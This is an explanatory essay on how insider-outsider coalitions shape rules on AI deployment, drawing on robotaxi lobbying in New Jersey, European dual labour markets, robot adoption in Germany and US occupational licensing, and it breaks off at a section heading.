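# Insider-outsider coalitions and the politics of regulating AI deployment

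## Insiders, outsiders and the rules on using AI

In July 2026 *Wired* reported that a lobbyist for the ride-hailing company Uber had circulated wording for a New Jersey law that would require human drivers to complete 85% of all rides for three years on any platform offering driverless rides. Uber has teamed up with some of the unions it once fought. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that takes bookings for driverless taxis through its own app, calls such rules unnecessary.

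eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) points out that the wording is not in the state's pending bill and that nobody has enacted it. It is still a fair example of the politics around the use of AI. Governments have begun to decide where AI systems may work and who must accompany them, and the people pressing for those decisions seldom agree on why. Drivers and dockworkers want to protect their jobs, companies want to hold off rivals, passengers and patients may want cheaper service, and other people fear that AI will do serious harm. Any two of these groups may back the same rule, so a list of its supporters is a poor guide to whether it makes anyone safer.

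### Insiders, outsiders and entrants

An *insider* is someone whose job, licence or contract is protected enough to make them costly to replace. *Outsiders* lack that protection. They include unemployed people, temporary and gig workers, newcomers to a trade, and people who cannot get or afford the service insiders sell. Economists first paired the two terms in work on wages, to explain why employers do not replace their staff with unemployed people who would work for less. An *entrant* is a worker, firm or AI system trying to get into a market that insiders hold. When the entrant is an AI system, the firm that owns it does the lobbying.

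A *deployment rule* sets who may use an AI system, where, or under what conditions, rather than how a developer builds it. For instance, a bill before the council of Washington, DC, would cap robotaxi fleets at 200 vehicles per operator, according to *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). A *human-presence rule* is a deployment rule that requires a person to operate, supervise or decide alongside the system. The radio station New Jersey 101.5 described one bill that would require a human driver in every autonomous vehicle for three years.

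Whether someone is an insider depends on the rival. Uber drivers are outsiders compared with salaried employees, and a decade ago they were entrants competing with licensed taxi drivers, who were then the insiders. Steinhorn (2026), in *Uber's About-Face*, remembers joining Uber in 2014 and finding "a deep hatred for the taxi industry" among colleagues. Against Waymo, Uber drivers are now the insiders, and in some states their main protection is that no law yet allows driverless cars. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, reports that an Illinois bill on driverless cars has stalled while rideshare drivers warn of job losses. The delay protects Chicago's drivers from Waymo, but not from Uber itself.

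Uber has changed places in the same way, and by September 2026 it was courting the taxi trade as an ally. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020 for roughly $4 billion and now depends on partners for the technology, while Waymo owns its own. If passengers can book a driverless car directly from its maker, they don't need Uber. Sellers (2026) reports in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, believes joint pressure has helped delay the rollout. Pastreich is not counting on Uber's support to last. Such an alliance, between workers and employers in one sector against others outside it, is called a *cross-class coalition*, and it may last only as long as both sides fear the same entrant.

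### What "safety" can mean

Nearly everyone in these disputes appeals to safety, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. One aim is to reduce errors and injuries when people use an AI system as intended. Another is to reduce deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. A third is to keep humans in control of very capable systems, so that their developers can still correct them or shut them down. A rule may help a lot with one of these aims and not help with the others.

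New Jersey's pending bill, S-1677, with its companion A-3968, would open a three-year pilot for fully driverless vehicles. Asianet Newsable reports that operators would need state approval and at least $5 million of insurance, and that the cars would need cameras plus two other types of sensor. These terms address injuries, such as those to a cyclist whom a robotaxi fails to see. They would not hinder someone planning a cyberattack with a chatbot or affect whether an AI laboratory can still switch off its own model.

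Misuse calls for other measures. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists monitoring usage for illicit requests among the safeguards that only the developer of a leading model could take charge of. If the law required it, such monitoring could catch the would-be hacker. It would not help with a car that misjudges a wet junction, and it could miss a model that works against its developer's intentions without a bad user, because nobody makes an illicit request in either case.

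Ball's list also includes research on alignment and control, which seeks ways to get a model to pursue what its developer intends and to contain it if it does not. A law that made developers carry out and apply this research would help people keep control of AI, but it would not reduce taxi crashes. Even if the research succeeded, it would not end misuse, because a model that does exactly what its user says will also obey a fraudster unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

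Rules that require a human presence can be confused with *frontier safety laws*, which target severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. A person behind the wheel of an autonomous taxi provides a kind of human control, but guards against collisions. Frontier safety laws also have different supporters and opponents from taxi rules. Ball's proposal excludes self-driving cars, on the tentative view that existing law suits them reasonably well, and covers only software that people can copy without limit and that its own makers do not fully understand. Ball also argues that regulating how people use AI cannot by itself address the dangers of the most capable systems, however well legislators design the rules. If that is right, a country could have strict deployment rules in every trade and still lack protection against the gravest risks.

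### Why a small group can beat a large one

Suppose a city requires a human driver in every taxi. The figures that follow are invented. The rule saves 20,000 drivers from losing $10,000 a year each, or $200 million in all. It also denies 4 million riders a cheaper service that would leave each of them $80 a year better off, or $320 million in all. The rule therefore costs $120 million a year more than it saves, but each driver has 125 times as much at stake as each rider.

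Now let someone on either side consider a phone call to a legislator that takes $5 worth of their time. On a plain money calculation the call is worth making only if

*p* × *s* > *c*,

where *s* is the caller's stake, *c* is the cost of the call and *p* is the amount by which it raises the chance of getting their way. Counting one year's stake, a driver should call if it shifts the odds by more than 1 in 2,000. A rider should call only if it shifts them by more than 1 in 16. Hardly any phone call has that much influence on a bill, so the riders stay out of it.

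The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group enjoys a favourable rule whether or not they helped to win it, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. In a very small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to pay for the whole campaign. In a large group, each share is too small, and people stay unorganised unless they have another reason to contribute, such as compulsory dues or a benefit reserved for members.

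By that standard, 20,000 drivers are also a large group, and even odds of 1 in 2,000 overstate a single call's chance of making a difference. But drivers may have a union, which riders lack. Dues of $100 per driver would raise $2 million. Fifty cents from each rider would raise as much, but only the companies whose apps they use have a list of riders and a way to bill them.

That exception matters a great deal in disputes over AI. A company with a large stake is a group of one, so it has no members who might leave the work to others, and it can speak for outsiders when their interests match its own. Tesla, which sells robotaxi rides in Texas, has asked New Jersey residents to write to their legislators against S-1677. EVwire reports that Tesla's campaign names parents, ageing residents, people with disabilities and rural communities as those who would lose. Uber's *Unlocking the Promise of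 Autonomy* (2026) also speaks for absent people, warning that driverless services gather in wealthy districts. It gives the example of San Francisco, where they have spread through some of the richest neighbourhoods but stayed out of nearby Oakland. Each company speaks for the outsiders who suit its case, which leaves out people who help neither company's case. Also missing are firms that do not exist yet, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the unorganised "latent" group of entrepreneurs.

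The arithmetic counts a dollar lost by a driver the same as a dollar gained by a rider, although losing $10,000 can make someone lose their home and $80 changes few people's lives. It also leaves out any increase or decrease in crashes. But it does show that there is room for a bargain. If the city let the driverless cars in and collected $50 a year from each rider, it could pay the drivers the full $200 million they would lose, and every rider would still be $30 ahead.

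### Baptists and bootleggers

Unequal stakes help to explain who turns up at the hearing, but not how a legislature can openly give a small group what it wants. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an answer drawn from experience in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach regulators how to cut costs, and found that some of the industries concerned were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that industry and labour both look to regulators to protect them from competitors, new technology and anything else that threatens profits or jobs.

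Yandle's name for the pattern, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from laws in parts of the United States that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for one day a week. The two groups didn't have to speak to each other. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban without the Baptists, and Yandle holds more generally that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, found from service in several US administrations that the moral appeals that succeed vary a good deal with who is in power.

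The two parties want different things from the text of a law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle points out that Baptists might gladly restrict drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would restrict only selling. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly equipment for cleaning the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty eastern coal, because the law removed power companies' reason to buy cleaner western coal. Yandle treats certain provisions as clues to such a coalition: standards that name a technology instead of a result, tougher terms for newcomers than for existing firms, and grandfather clauses, which exempt those already operating.

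Uber plays both parts in New Jersey. In a paper that Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) reported on in May, the company defends a "hybrid network" of human drivers and robotaxis. It argues that drivers need time to adapt, poorer neighbourhoods need service and some passengers need a person to help them into the car. Uber says that one autonomous vehicle in California does the work of about four drivers. It also says that drivers' hourly earnings fell in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with driverless-only services, but held steady in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where robotaxis share Uber's app. Uber made these comparisons itself, and the cities differ in many ways besides whose app the robotaxis use. The worry about drivers is still reasonable, but Uber has the most to gain if legislators share it.

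### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The competitors must then raise their prices or leave the market, and the firm gains their customers. Economists call this *raising rivals' costs*. The firm earns *rent*, meaning income above what a firm or worker would earn if others could compete freely.

The 85% wording would work this way by requiring a platform to supply 85 rides with a human driver for every 15 driverless ones. Uber could comply without changing anything, because robotaxis make up less than 0.5% of its trips. A company whose app offers only driverless cars would have to recruit enough drivers to provide nearly six human-driven rides for each driverless one, or put its cars on a platform that already has the drivers. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, describes the result as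 a gate that Uber controls and every rival must pass through.

Some critics say that leading AI developers support safety legislation for the same reason. The R Street Institute makes this charge, arguing that compliance costs weigh most on small firms and newcomers, though it allows that such alliances "need not be cynical". The institute also argues for private governance in place of public regulation, and its account of incentives is not evidence that any particular law came about this way.

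### Motive and merit

A rule is not bad just because its backers stand to gain from it. Whether it prevents injuries depends on what it requires and who enforces it. Another of Yandle's examples shows this, perhaps better than he intended. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The closures preserved the owls' forest even as lumber prices soared and Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with extensive land of its own, reported quarterly earnings up 81% on the year before.

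Yandle's theory gives a reason not to judge rules by their supporters' motives. If lasting regulation needs both Baptists and bootleggers, then good and bad rules alike will have bootleggers behind them, so a bootlegger's support doesn't show whether a rule is good. Interested parties can also help enforce rules, as when a drivers' union reports a company that sends out cars without the supervisor the law requires.

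Motive is still a reason to examine a rule's details. The sensor requirement in S-1677 would shut out Tesla, whose robotaxis navigate by camera alone, and it specifies a technology, which is on Yandle's list of clues. The sponsor, State Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist who took up the issue after riding in a Waymo. "This is not anti-Tesla," he said, according to Electrek. "I'm pro-New Jersey safety." A second kind of sensor is a plausible safeguard when glare or darkness defeats a camera. Legislators could instead set a maximum crash rate and let each company decide how to meet it, but serious crashes are rare, so a small fleet would have to drive for a long time before anyone could measure its rate with confidence. The requirement is therefore defensible as a safety rule, even though it would hurt one competitor.

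The 85% quota is harder to justify on safety grounds, because the share of trips that human drivers complete has no bearing on how safely the remaining cars drive. Uber argues that a mixed network lets robotaxis expand gradually, where the technology performs well. But a limit on fleet size would achieve that directly, without forcing anyone onto a shared platform.

### Questions to put to a rule

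The same questions apply to a robotaxi bill, a licensing law or a union contract. Who gained from the rule, and who lost? Who had a stake in it but was absent from the negotiations? What did the final text require, as opposed to what its supporters had asked for? Would the rule lapse if the AI system proved safe, or if somebody compensated the workers?

That last question is the most useful for telling whether a rule protects people from danger or protects income. A rule against injuries loses its purpose once the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and a rule to protect livelihoods loses its purpose once the drivers are fully compensated for their losses. If neither event would end the rule, it may be protecting somebody's market position, or it may serve another purpose. For example, a passenger with a folding wheelchair needs a person's help however well the car drives. The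 question is worth asking before a rule passes because, Yandle warns, groups do not readily give up a regulation they won through a long political fight.

In New Jersey the quota would benefit Uber and, for a while, the state's drivers. It would hurt Waymo and, if driverless trips turn out to be cheaper or safer, the riders who would have to wait longer for them. Uber writes that autonomous vehicles could help prevent tens of thousands of traffic deaths a year, so its case for the quota does not depend on the cars being dangerous. The wording sets an end date three years on, which neither a perfect safety record nor compensating every driver in the state would bring forward.

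## Labour-market reform in countries with two-tier workforces

New Jersey's drivers want protection from a competitor that has not yet arrived, whereas permanent employees in much of continental Europe have been protected for decades, mostly from competition with other workers. Their employers must pay heavily to dismiss them, while temporary staff doing similar work can lose their jobs whenever a contract ends. Economists call this a *dual labour market*. Governments have reformed these markets many times since the 1970s, and the results give some idea of what incumbents will ask for when they face competition from AI systems.

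### The cost of replacing someone

Lindbeck and Snower (2002), in *The Insider-Outsider Theory*, explain insiders' power by the cost of replacing them. An employer who wants a cheaper worker may have to pay severance, fight a lawsuit, advertise the job, and accept slower work while the recruit learns. As long as this costs more than the lower wage would save, the current employee is safe and can ask for a raise.

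Insiders can raise some of these costs themselves by pressing politicians for longer notice periods or refusing to help a colleague who has agreed to work for less. Lindbeck and Snower therefore expect insiders to have some power even where unions are weak and the law protects few jobs, as in the United States. They also treat insider status as a matter of degree. A recruit begins as an entrant and becomes an insider after staying long enough to be as costly to replace as existing insiders.

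In the simplest version of their model, replacing an insider costs the firm

*c* = *g* + *h* + *f*,

where *g* is the output lost because a recruit is less productive, *h* is the cost of hiring and *f* is the cost of dismissal. If an entrant earns *e*, the firm will pay an insider up to *c* more than that before it does better to replace them. How much of *c* the insider actually gets depends on bargaining strength, μ, which runs from 0 to 1. The insider's wage is therefore

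*w* = *e* + μ*c*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an entrant earns 30,000 a year and replacing an insider costs 8,000, made up of 3,000 in lost output, 1,000 for recruitment and 4,000 in severance pay. An insider with all the bargaining power can earn up to 38,000, and one with half of it earns 34,000.

Lindbeck and Snower had human rivals in mind, but they point out that any supplier gains market power when its customers find it costly to switch. Suppose an AI system can do the insider's job equally well for 22,000 a year, plus 6,000 to install it. With severance, replacing the insider with the system costs 32,000 in the first year, so the ceiling on the insider's wage drops from 38,000 to 32,000. The insider loses bargaining power even if the employer never buys the system.

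A deployment rule can raise the ceiling back to 38,000. If the law requires a paid supervisor for the AI system, at 9,000 a year, replacing the insider with AI costs 41,000, and a human entrant is again the cheapest replacement. A stricter rule on AI would not raise the ceiling further, because the insider would still face competition from other people.

High replacement costs discourage firms from dismissing people in a slump as well as from hiring in a boom, so Lindbeck and Snower accept that the direct effect on employment could go either way. They expect the effect through wages to be clearer. Higher pay for insiders makes each future employee more expensive, and insiders also have a reason to keep entrants' pay up, since a firm with cheap junior staff may decide to do without the senior ones.

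### Why parties of the left might side with insiders

Rueda (2005), in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies*, argues that social democratic parties have good reasons not to narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders, even though they were founded to defend workers. Outsiders take less part in politics, and they want public money for training, job creation and unemployment benefits, while insiders want strict laws on dismissal. Insiders would have to help pay for the spending outsiders want, which might also prepare other people to compete with them. In a 1996 survey of European countries, outsiders were more willing than insiders to pay higher taxes to create jobs, while insiders were the most likely to call a secure job very important.

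Rueda then compared the policies of left and right governments in 16 rich democracies between 1973 and 1995, controlling for unemployment, economic growth, union membership and openness to trade. Left governments did not spend significantly more on training and job programmes or on unemployment benefits, but they did raise the severance pay owed to a manual worker with ten years' service. A change from a right-wing to a left-wing government was associated with an immediate increase of 0.148 of a month's pay, which would grow to 4.1 months' pay if the left stayed in power indefinitely.

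The long-run effect of about four months is sensitive to small errors in estimation. Rueda estimated that 96.4% of one year's severance entitlement carries over to the next, so the long-run effect is 0.148 divided by 0.036. Had the estimate been 95%, which is well within its margin of error, the effect would have been about three months. The link between left government and severance entitlements also disappears when party manifestos, instead of expert judgements, are used to place governments on the left–right scale. Rueda suggests that left parties protect insiders without advertising it. He may be right, but the finding then depends on how accurately the experts placed the parties.

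Other political scientists doubt that the left has abandoned outsiders. Hanna Schwander argues that social democrats also campaign for contested voters by offering policies, such as training, that help both outsiders and the wider economy. In *Insider Outsider Representation and Social Democratic Labor Market Policy*, Buergisser and Kurer (2019) point out that classic protected jobs are often in shrinking industries, so the workers who hold them are a poor base for an electoral majority.

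Rueda also describes how the conflict fades when insiders begin to fear unemployment. They become much keener on training and benefits, and left governments then spend more on both. AI could have this effect on office workers who have never had to worry about their jobs.

### Bargains between employers and core workers

*Institutionalizing Dualism* (Palier and Thelen 2010) puts less weight on parties and more on employers. It examines France and Germany after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when both countries wanted to save their struggling large manufacturers. Firms sent older workers into early retirement and made plant-level deals with the rest, who accepted more flexible and intensive work in return for job security. They outsourced cleaning, security, transport and other less productive tasks to companies with cheaper staff who had less job security. Managers and core workers thus formed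 a cross-class coalition, and people outside the plant absorbed much of the adjustment.

Governments then changed the law accordingly. In 1972, German firms could use an agency worker for at most three months. Germany raised the limit to twelve months by 1997 and removed it in 2003, but left the protection of permanent staff largely unchanged. At one German car plant, temporary workers came to make up 29% of the workforce. In France, fixed-term, part-time and agency jobs rose from 3% of employment in 1970 to more than 25% in 2007, when they accounted for 70% of new contracts.

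French negotiations in 1983 show how the bargain worked. The unions refused to give up a rule that employers needed official permission for layoffs, but they were willing to let fixed-term contracts run for eighteen months instead of six or twelve. That agreement was never adopted, but a Socialist government loosened the rules on temporary work in 1985, and a conservative one loosened them further in 1986. When the Socialists returned to office in 1988, they kept these changes and restored some of the protection against layoffs that the conservatives had removed.

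In Germany, outsiders' work in "mini-jobs", small part-time jobs on which workers pay no social insurance contributions, helped to fund insiders' benefits. A 1999 reform made employers pay 22% of mini-job wages into the insurance funds, which were short of money. Most mini-jobbers gained little from the reform, since their jobs carry no unemployment insurance and only a trivial pension. The metalworkers' union, which had worried about supporting mini-jobbers out of its own members' contributions, welcomed the law once it had passed. By 2005, 4.7 million people had a mini-job as their main job, up from about 2 million in 1991.

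Palier and Thelen use this history to argue against Rueda. Governments of both left and right went along with the coalition, and the divide is narrower in the Nordic countries, where social democrats have been strongest. Some of the laws that made plant-level deals easier were even meant to strengthen labour. This implies that, for AI, a change of government may matter less than whether large employers and their existing staff can settle their differences in ways that leave others worse off.

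### Objections to the divide

Classifying workers as insiders or outsiders by their contracts can put them in the wrong group. A translator with a permanent post may have worse prospects than a nurse on a temporary contract who can find another job within a week. IFOW's *Labor market dualization and insider–outsider divides*, a summary of an article by Schwander, favours classifying people by their risk of ending up in insecure work. By that measure, a new technology can make people outsiders before their contracts change.

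Busemeyer and Kemmerling (2019) note in *Dualization, stratification, liberalization, or what?* that Germany's Hartz reforms of the early 2000s placed most of the burden on supposed outsiders, yet insiders protested at least as strongly because they thought they might be next. Busemeyer and Kemmerling also doubt that unions set out to create a two-tier workforce. Under pressure to deregulate, unions had to choose "between two evils" and defended their own members first.

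A more basic objection is that the main conflict is between organised labour and market forces, with insiders and outsiders on the same side. Marques, Branco and colleagues, in *Competitive and Inclusive Solidarity in Contemporary Labour Markets*, contrast two programmes for helping precarious workers. One tightens the rules on temporary jobs but loosens regulation elsewhere, so that outsiders can compete for good positions. The other also tightens those rules but keeps everyone's existing protection, on the view that a loss for permanent staff will eventually hurt everybody.

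Recent European experience gives this view some support. Many EU countries relaxed protection for permanent staff after the early 2000s, yet Marques and colleagues report that temporary work became more common among the young. In 2002, 41.1% of workers aged 15 to 24 had a fixed-term contract, and by 2024 the share had reached 51.0%. If strict protection were what pushed young people into temporary work, relaxing it should have lowered that share. The share might have risen even more without the reforms, so the figures don't settle the matter, but they make it hard to treat insiders' protection as the only cause.

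Outsiders have trouble defending themselves because they have little in common beyond their insecurity, and many move in and out of work. *Seeking a way in/resisting a way out* (Rennick and Žilović, 2025) describes an exception in Tunisia, where unemployed graduates formed their own union and campaigned for jobs after the 2011 revolution. Governments calmed the protests with limited concessions that divided the movement.

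### Who bears the cost of automation

The arrival of industrial robots in Germany is a test case in which the newcomers are machines. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) follows employment in 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. There was no count of robots by region, so the study predicts each region's exposure from its mix of industries in 1994 and the number of robots each industry later installed nationally. To rule out German business conditions as the cause of changes in both robot adoption and jobs, it uses robot adoption in seven other European countries as an independent guide to which industries were becoming easier to automate.

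Total employment hardly changed, because new service jobs made up for those lost in manufacturing. The manufacturing losses were uneven. The table shows the change in manufacturing employment, as a percentage of its 1994 level, for each additional predicted robot per 1,000 workers, with regions grouped by the share of workers in a union.

| Workers in manufacturing in 2014 | All regions | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
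|---|---|---|---|
| In manufacturing in 1994, still at the same plant | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| In manufacturing in 1994, now at another plant | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Started work after 1994 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Came from other sectors, regions or non-employment | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.47 | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Robots made existing workers more likely to stay at their plant, usually in a new occupation. Those who left found it harder to get another manufacturing job, so incumbents as a group still lost slightly. But more than half of the total decline came from young people whom manufacturers did not hire. Many of them found work in services instead, and more went to university, so Dauth and colleagues think the young may not have been worse off in the end.

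The results by union strength complicate the insider-outsider theory. Where unions were stronger, plants kept twice as many incumbents, as the theory predicts. But young people also lost less there, whereas one would expect them to lose more if protecting insiders simply shifted losses to newcomers. The estimates for young people are imprecise, and heavily unionised regions may differ in other ways, but the results fit better with the idea that organised labour can protect both groups.

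Evidence on generative AI is newer and harder to interpret. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses employment records from 21 US states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. Between 2022 and the end of 2025, young workers' employment in the most exposed industries fell by about 16% (0.178 log points) relative to other industries, after subtracting the same gap for the older group. Employment in exposed industries fell by about 13% among young workers and held steady or rose slightly among older ones.

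A separate household survey, which runs to September 2026 and classifies people by occupation, shows a relative decline of about 12%, although the absolute number of young people in exposed jobs barely changed. The estimated decline shrinks to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when every combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally rather than by size.

AI may not have caused the relative decline in young people's employment in exposed industries. Meng and Chen applied the same method to the recessions that began in 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI, and found relative declines of about the same size, although in those recessions exposed industries shed older workers too. They also could not rule out interest rates as an explanation, or tell whether employers were hiring fewer young people or losing the ones they had. That last distinction matters because insiders'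 protection should mainly affect hiring.

Other recent studies, as Meng and Chen report them, disagree:

- In US payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) found weaker employment at ages 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations gained.
- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found slower junior hiring inside firms that had adopted AI.
- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no early-career decline linked to adoption in Denmark.
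- Palladino and colleagues (2026) found that French employers both hired fewer young people into exposed permanent jobs and ended fewer of their contracts.

The French result most closely matches the German robot study, with fewer people entering jobs and more security for those already employed. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026) note that Sweden's seniority rules encourage firms to shed their newest staff first whatever the cause, so job losses concentrated among the young do not by themselves prove that AI replaced them.

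### What this implies for rules on AI

The wage example shows why newcomers are exposed. Replacing an insider with the AI system costs 32,000, but using the system to fill a vacancy costs 28,000, because there is no severance to pay. A human recruit costs 34,000, including recruitment and the output lost during training, and would have to accept a wage of 24,000 to compete. The employer therefore keeps any insider who will work for 32,000 or less and fills the vacancy with the system, so young people are not hired even though no one loses a job.

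Two rules would restore the insider's old ceiling. One requires a paid supervisor for every AI system, at 9,000 a year, and the other adds 6,000 to the severance of anyone an AI system replaces.

| | Insider's ceiling | Cheapest way to fill a vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 38,000 | Human recruit, 34,000 |
| AI system, no rule | 32,000 | AI system, 28,000 |
| AI system, supervisor required | 38,000 | Human recruit, 34,000 |
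| AI system, extra severance | 38,000 | AI system, 28,000 |

Over a single year, the insider does equally well under either rule. The employer strongly prefers the severance rule, which allows AI to fill any future vacancy and costs nothing until someone is dismissed. If the two negotiate without anyone representing future recruits, they are likely to agree on that rule or on a promise of no layoffs, which works in the same way. This would resemble the French and German bargain, except that employers would use AI instead of temporary staff.

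An employer can spread a one-off severance payment over many years of using an AI system, while a supervisor costs money every year, so a 30-year-old insider should prefer the supervisor. A colleague close to retirement has less reason to care. A union also needs new members to replace those who retire, so it has an interest in keeping vacancies open to people. And if insiders fear AI enough, Rueda's findings suggest that they will also back training and benefits for outsiders, since insiders may soon need these themselves.

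The choice of rule also affects safety. A supervisor may catch some of the system's errors if given enough time and authority. Extra severance does not reduce errors, so the rule that employers and their existing staff can most easily agree on may not make customers safer or help young applicants.

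## Occupational licensing in the United States, 1870 to 2020

Severance pay doesn't protect self-employed workers such as dentists and plumbers, whose customers can leave without notice. Many of them rely instead on an *occupational licence*, the legal permission required to do certain work. About a fifth of American workers hold one, twice the share who belong to a union.

*The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces licensing laws back to 1870. Its database, which Carollo coded by hand from the text of the laws, records when each of 48 states began to regulate more than 250 occupations. It separates licensing from two milder kinds of rule. Under certification, anyone may do the work but only qualified people may use a certain title. Under registration, workers must notify the state but need no qualification.

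Licensing laws covered about 6% of workers in 1950 and 23% in 2020. If states had passed no new laws after 1950, growth in the jobs they already licensed would have raised the share to only 12%. States eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules with licensing, but fewer than 5% of all the policies ended permanently. Legislators repealed only a fraction of those, sometimes after the trade had nearly vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. Court rulings and built-in expiry dates ended the others. This record is a good reason to include an expiry date in any rule on AI, such as the three years in Uber's New Jersey wording.

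### A model with two reasons to license

Carollo and colleagues begin with a model in which a politician weighs public welfare against contributions from professional associations. A licence requires entrants to train, which deters some of them and may improve the service. Both effects raise the pay of those who remain.

Consider a small increase in the required training, and ignore licence fees. Let *b* be the percentage by which it raises what customers will pay for the service, and *t* its average cost to workers as a percentage of income. Pay in the occupation then rises by

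*r* = (ε*b* + σ*t*) / (ε + σ),

where ε measures how readily customers switch to other services and σ how readily workers change occupation. The public gains only if *b* is greater than *t*, meaning that customers value the training at more than it costs. The association's members gain if *r* is greater than *a*, their own cost of meeting the requirement.

Suppose ε and σ are equal, and that the training is worth 1% to customers but costs the average worker 3%. Pay rises by 2% and the public loses. Members who must also train lose 1%, so they should oppose the rule. But if a grandfather clause exempts them, they gain the full 2% and have reason to lobby for the rule. When *a* equals *t*, the members' gain is ε(*b* − *t*)/(ε + σ), which is positive exactly when the public gains too. Exemptions, which most licensing laws contain, mean that members can gain while the public loses. An association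 that asks for a standard its own members must meet therefore gives better evidence of the standard's value than one that asks for an exemption.

The politician in the model gives the welfare of unorganised people a weight of ψ and that of organised workers a weight of 1 + ψ. Even if ψ is zero, so that unorganised people have no weight, the politician tends to license occupations where customers value training, because higher demand raises organised workers' pay and they reward the politician for it. So even if states license dangerous jobs more often than safe ones, legislators may not have cared about the danger.

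### Risk, neighbours and party

States license risky jobs more often. Carollo and colleagues used a statistical model to predict, from written lists of each occupation's tasks, how serious errors would be, how complex the work was and how much contact it involved with the public. They used these predictions instead of workers' own ratings because having a licence might lead workers to overstate how critical their job is. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on the seriousness of errors and related features was 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and it was 9 points for contact with the public.

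States also tended to regulate the riskier occupations first. Between 1900 and 1950 they extended regulation to less risky and less complex work, such as hairdressing and manicuring. Barbers and cosmetologists still score below average on both risk and complexity, yet every state licenses them.

States copied one another too. Between 1980 and 2020, the chance that a state would start regulating a given occupation in a given year was about 1%. It was 1.5 percentage points higher if all the neighbouring states already regulated that occupation than if none did. Party control mattered less. The chance was about 0.2 points higher when Democrats held the whole state government and 0.3 points lower when Republicans did. These are correlations, and neighbouring states may face the same problems. But early in the century a typical rule that caught on took 35 years to reach 25 states, and after 1950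 it took about half as long.

### Competition from immigrants

To test whether competition leads to licensing, Carollo and colleagues predicted how many immigrants each occupation in each state would receive, using patterns that the state's own plans were unlikely to affect. Comparing occupations by the number of immigrants they actually had would mislead if immigrants avoided states that were about to restrict their trade, or went where work was plentiful.

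For each country of origin, the predicted number of new migrants in an occupation in a given state is the product of three numbers: recent arrivals in the whole United States, the share of earlier migrants from that country who lived in the state, and the share of those in other states who worked in the occupation. If 100,000 Italians arrived over five years, 30% of earlier Italian migrants lived in New York, and 2% of those elsewhere were barbers, the prediction would be 600 new Italian barbers in New York. Adding the predictions for all countries and dividing by the number of native-born barbers in the state gives the predicted competition per native-born barber.

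The results cover laws passed between 1870 and 1940. In a year when at least one state regulated an occupation, one extra predicted immigrant per native worker raised a given state's chance of regulating it by about 11 percentage points, or 13 for licensing alone. That would be an enormous influx, and one extra immigrant for every ten native workers corresponds to about 1 point. Counting arrivals over ten years instead of five reduces the effect of one extra immigrant per native worker to between 2 and 3 points.

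Of the study's results, this one comes closest to showing self-interest, because dental errors do not become more dangerous when more foreign dentists arrive. Many of the laws also required citizenship or knowledge of English. Predicted immigration matched actual immigration less closely after a state regulated an occupation, which suggests that the laws kept immigrants out. Still, some legislators may have distrusted foreign training, and the data cannot separate that worry from a wish to protect local practitioners. If workers respond to AI systems as they did to immigrants, demands for new licences will come first from the occupations that AI enters fastest, even if its errors do more harm elsewhere.

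### What an association can achieve

Practitioners founded their associations at different times in different states, so Carollo and colleagues could compare the same occupation in states with and without one. They used the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including medicine, law, nursing and accountancy. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation had risen by just over 20 percentage points. That chance had not been trending upward beforehand, and the founding of national associations had no such effect. An earlier draft by Carollo and colleagues (2022) put the increase at about 15 points, so the size of the estimate depends on the data and method.

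The effect was largest for accountants, nurses and pharmacists. There was no effect for civil engineers, whose national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. This exception suggests that the effect came from lobbying and not just from the growth of the profession.

However, the date an association was founded may itself have depended on the prospects for a law. Maryland's nurses wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of all the nursing associations. Practitioners who organised to win a law may have done so when legislators seemed receptive, and a flat trend beforehand would not rule that out. The estimate also does not show why they wanted the law. In a story from 1952, possibly invented, a governor asks a trade's representatives whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly, and their spokesman says they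 are interested in "a little of each."

### Who sits on the boards

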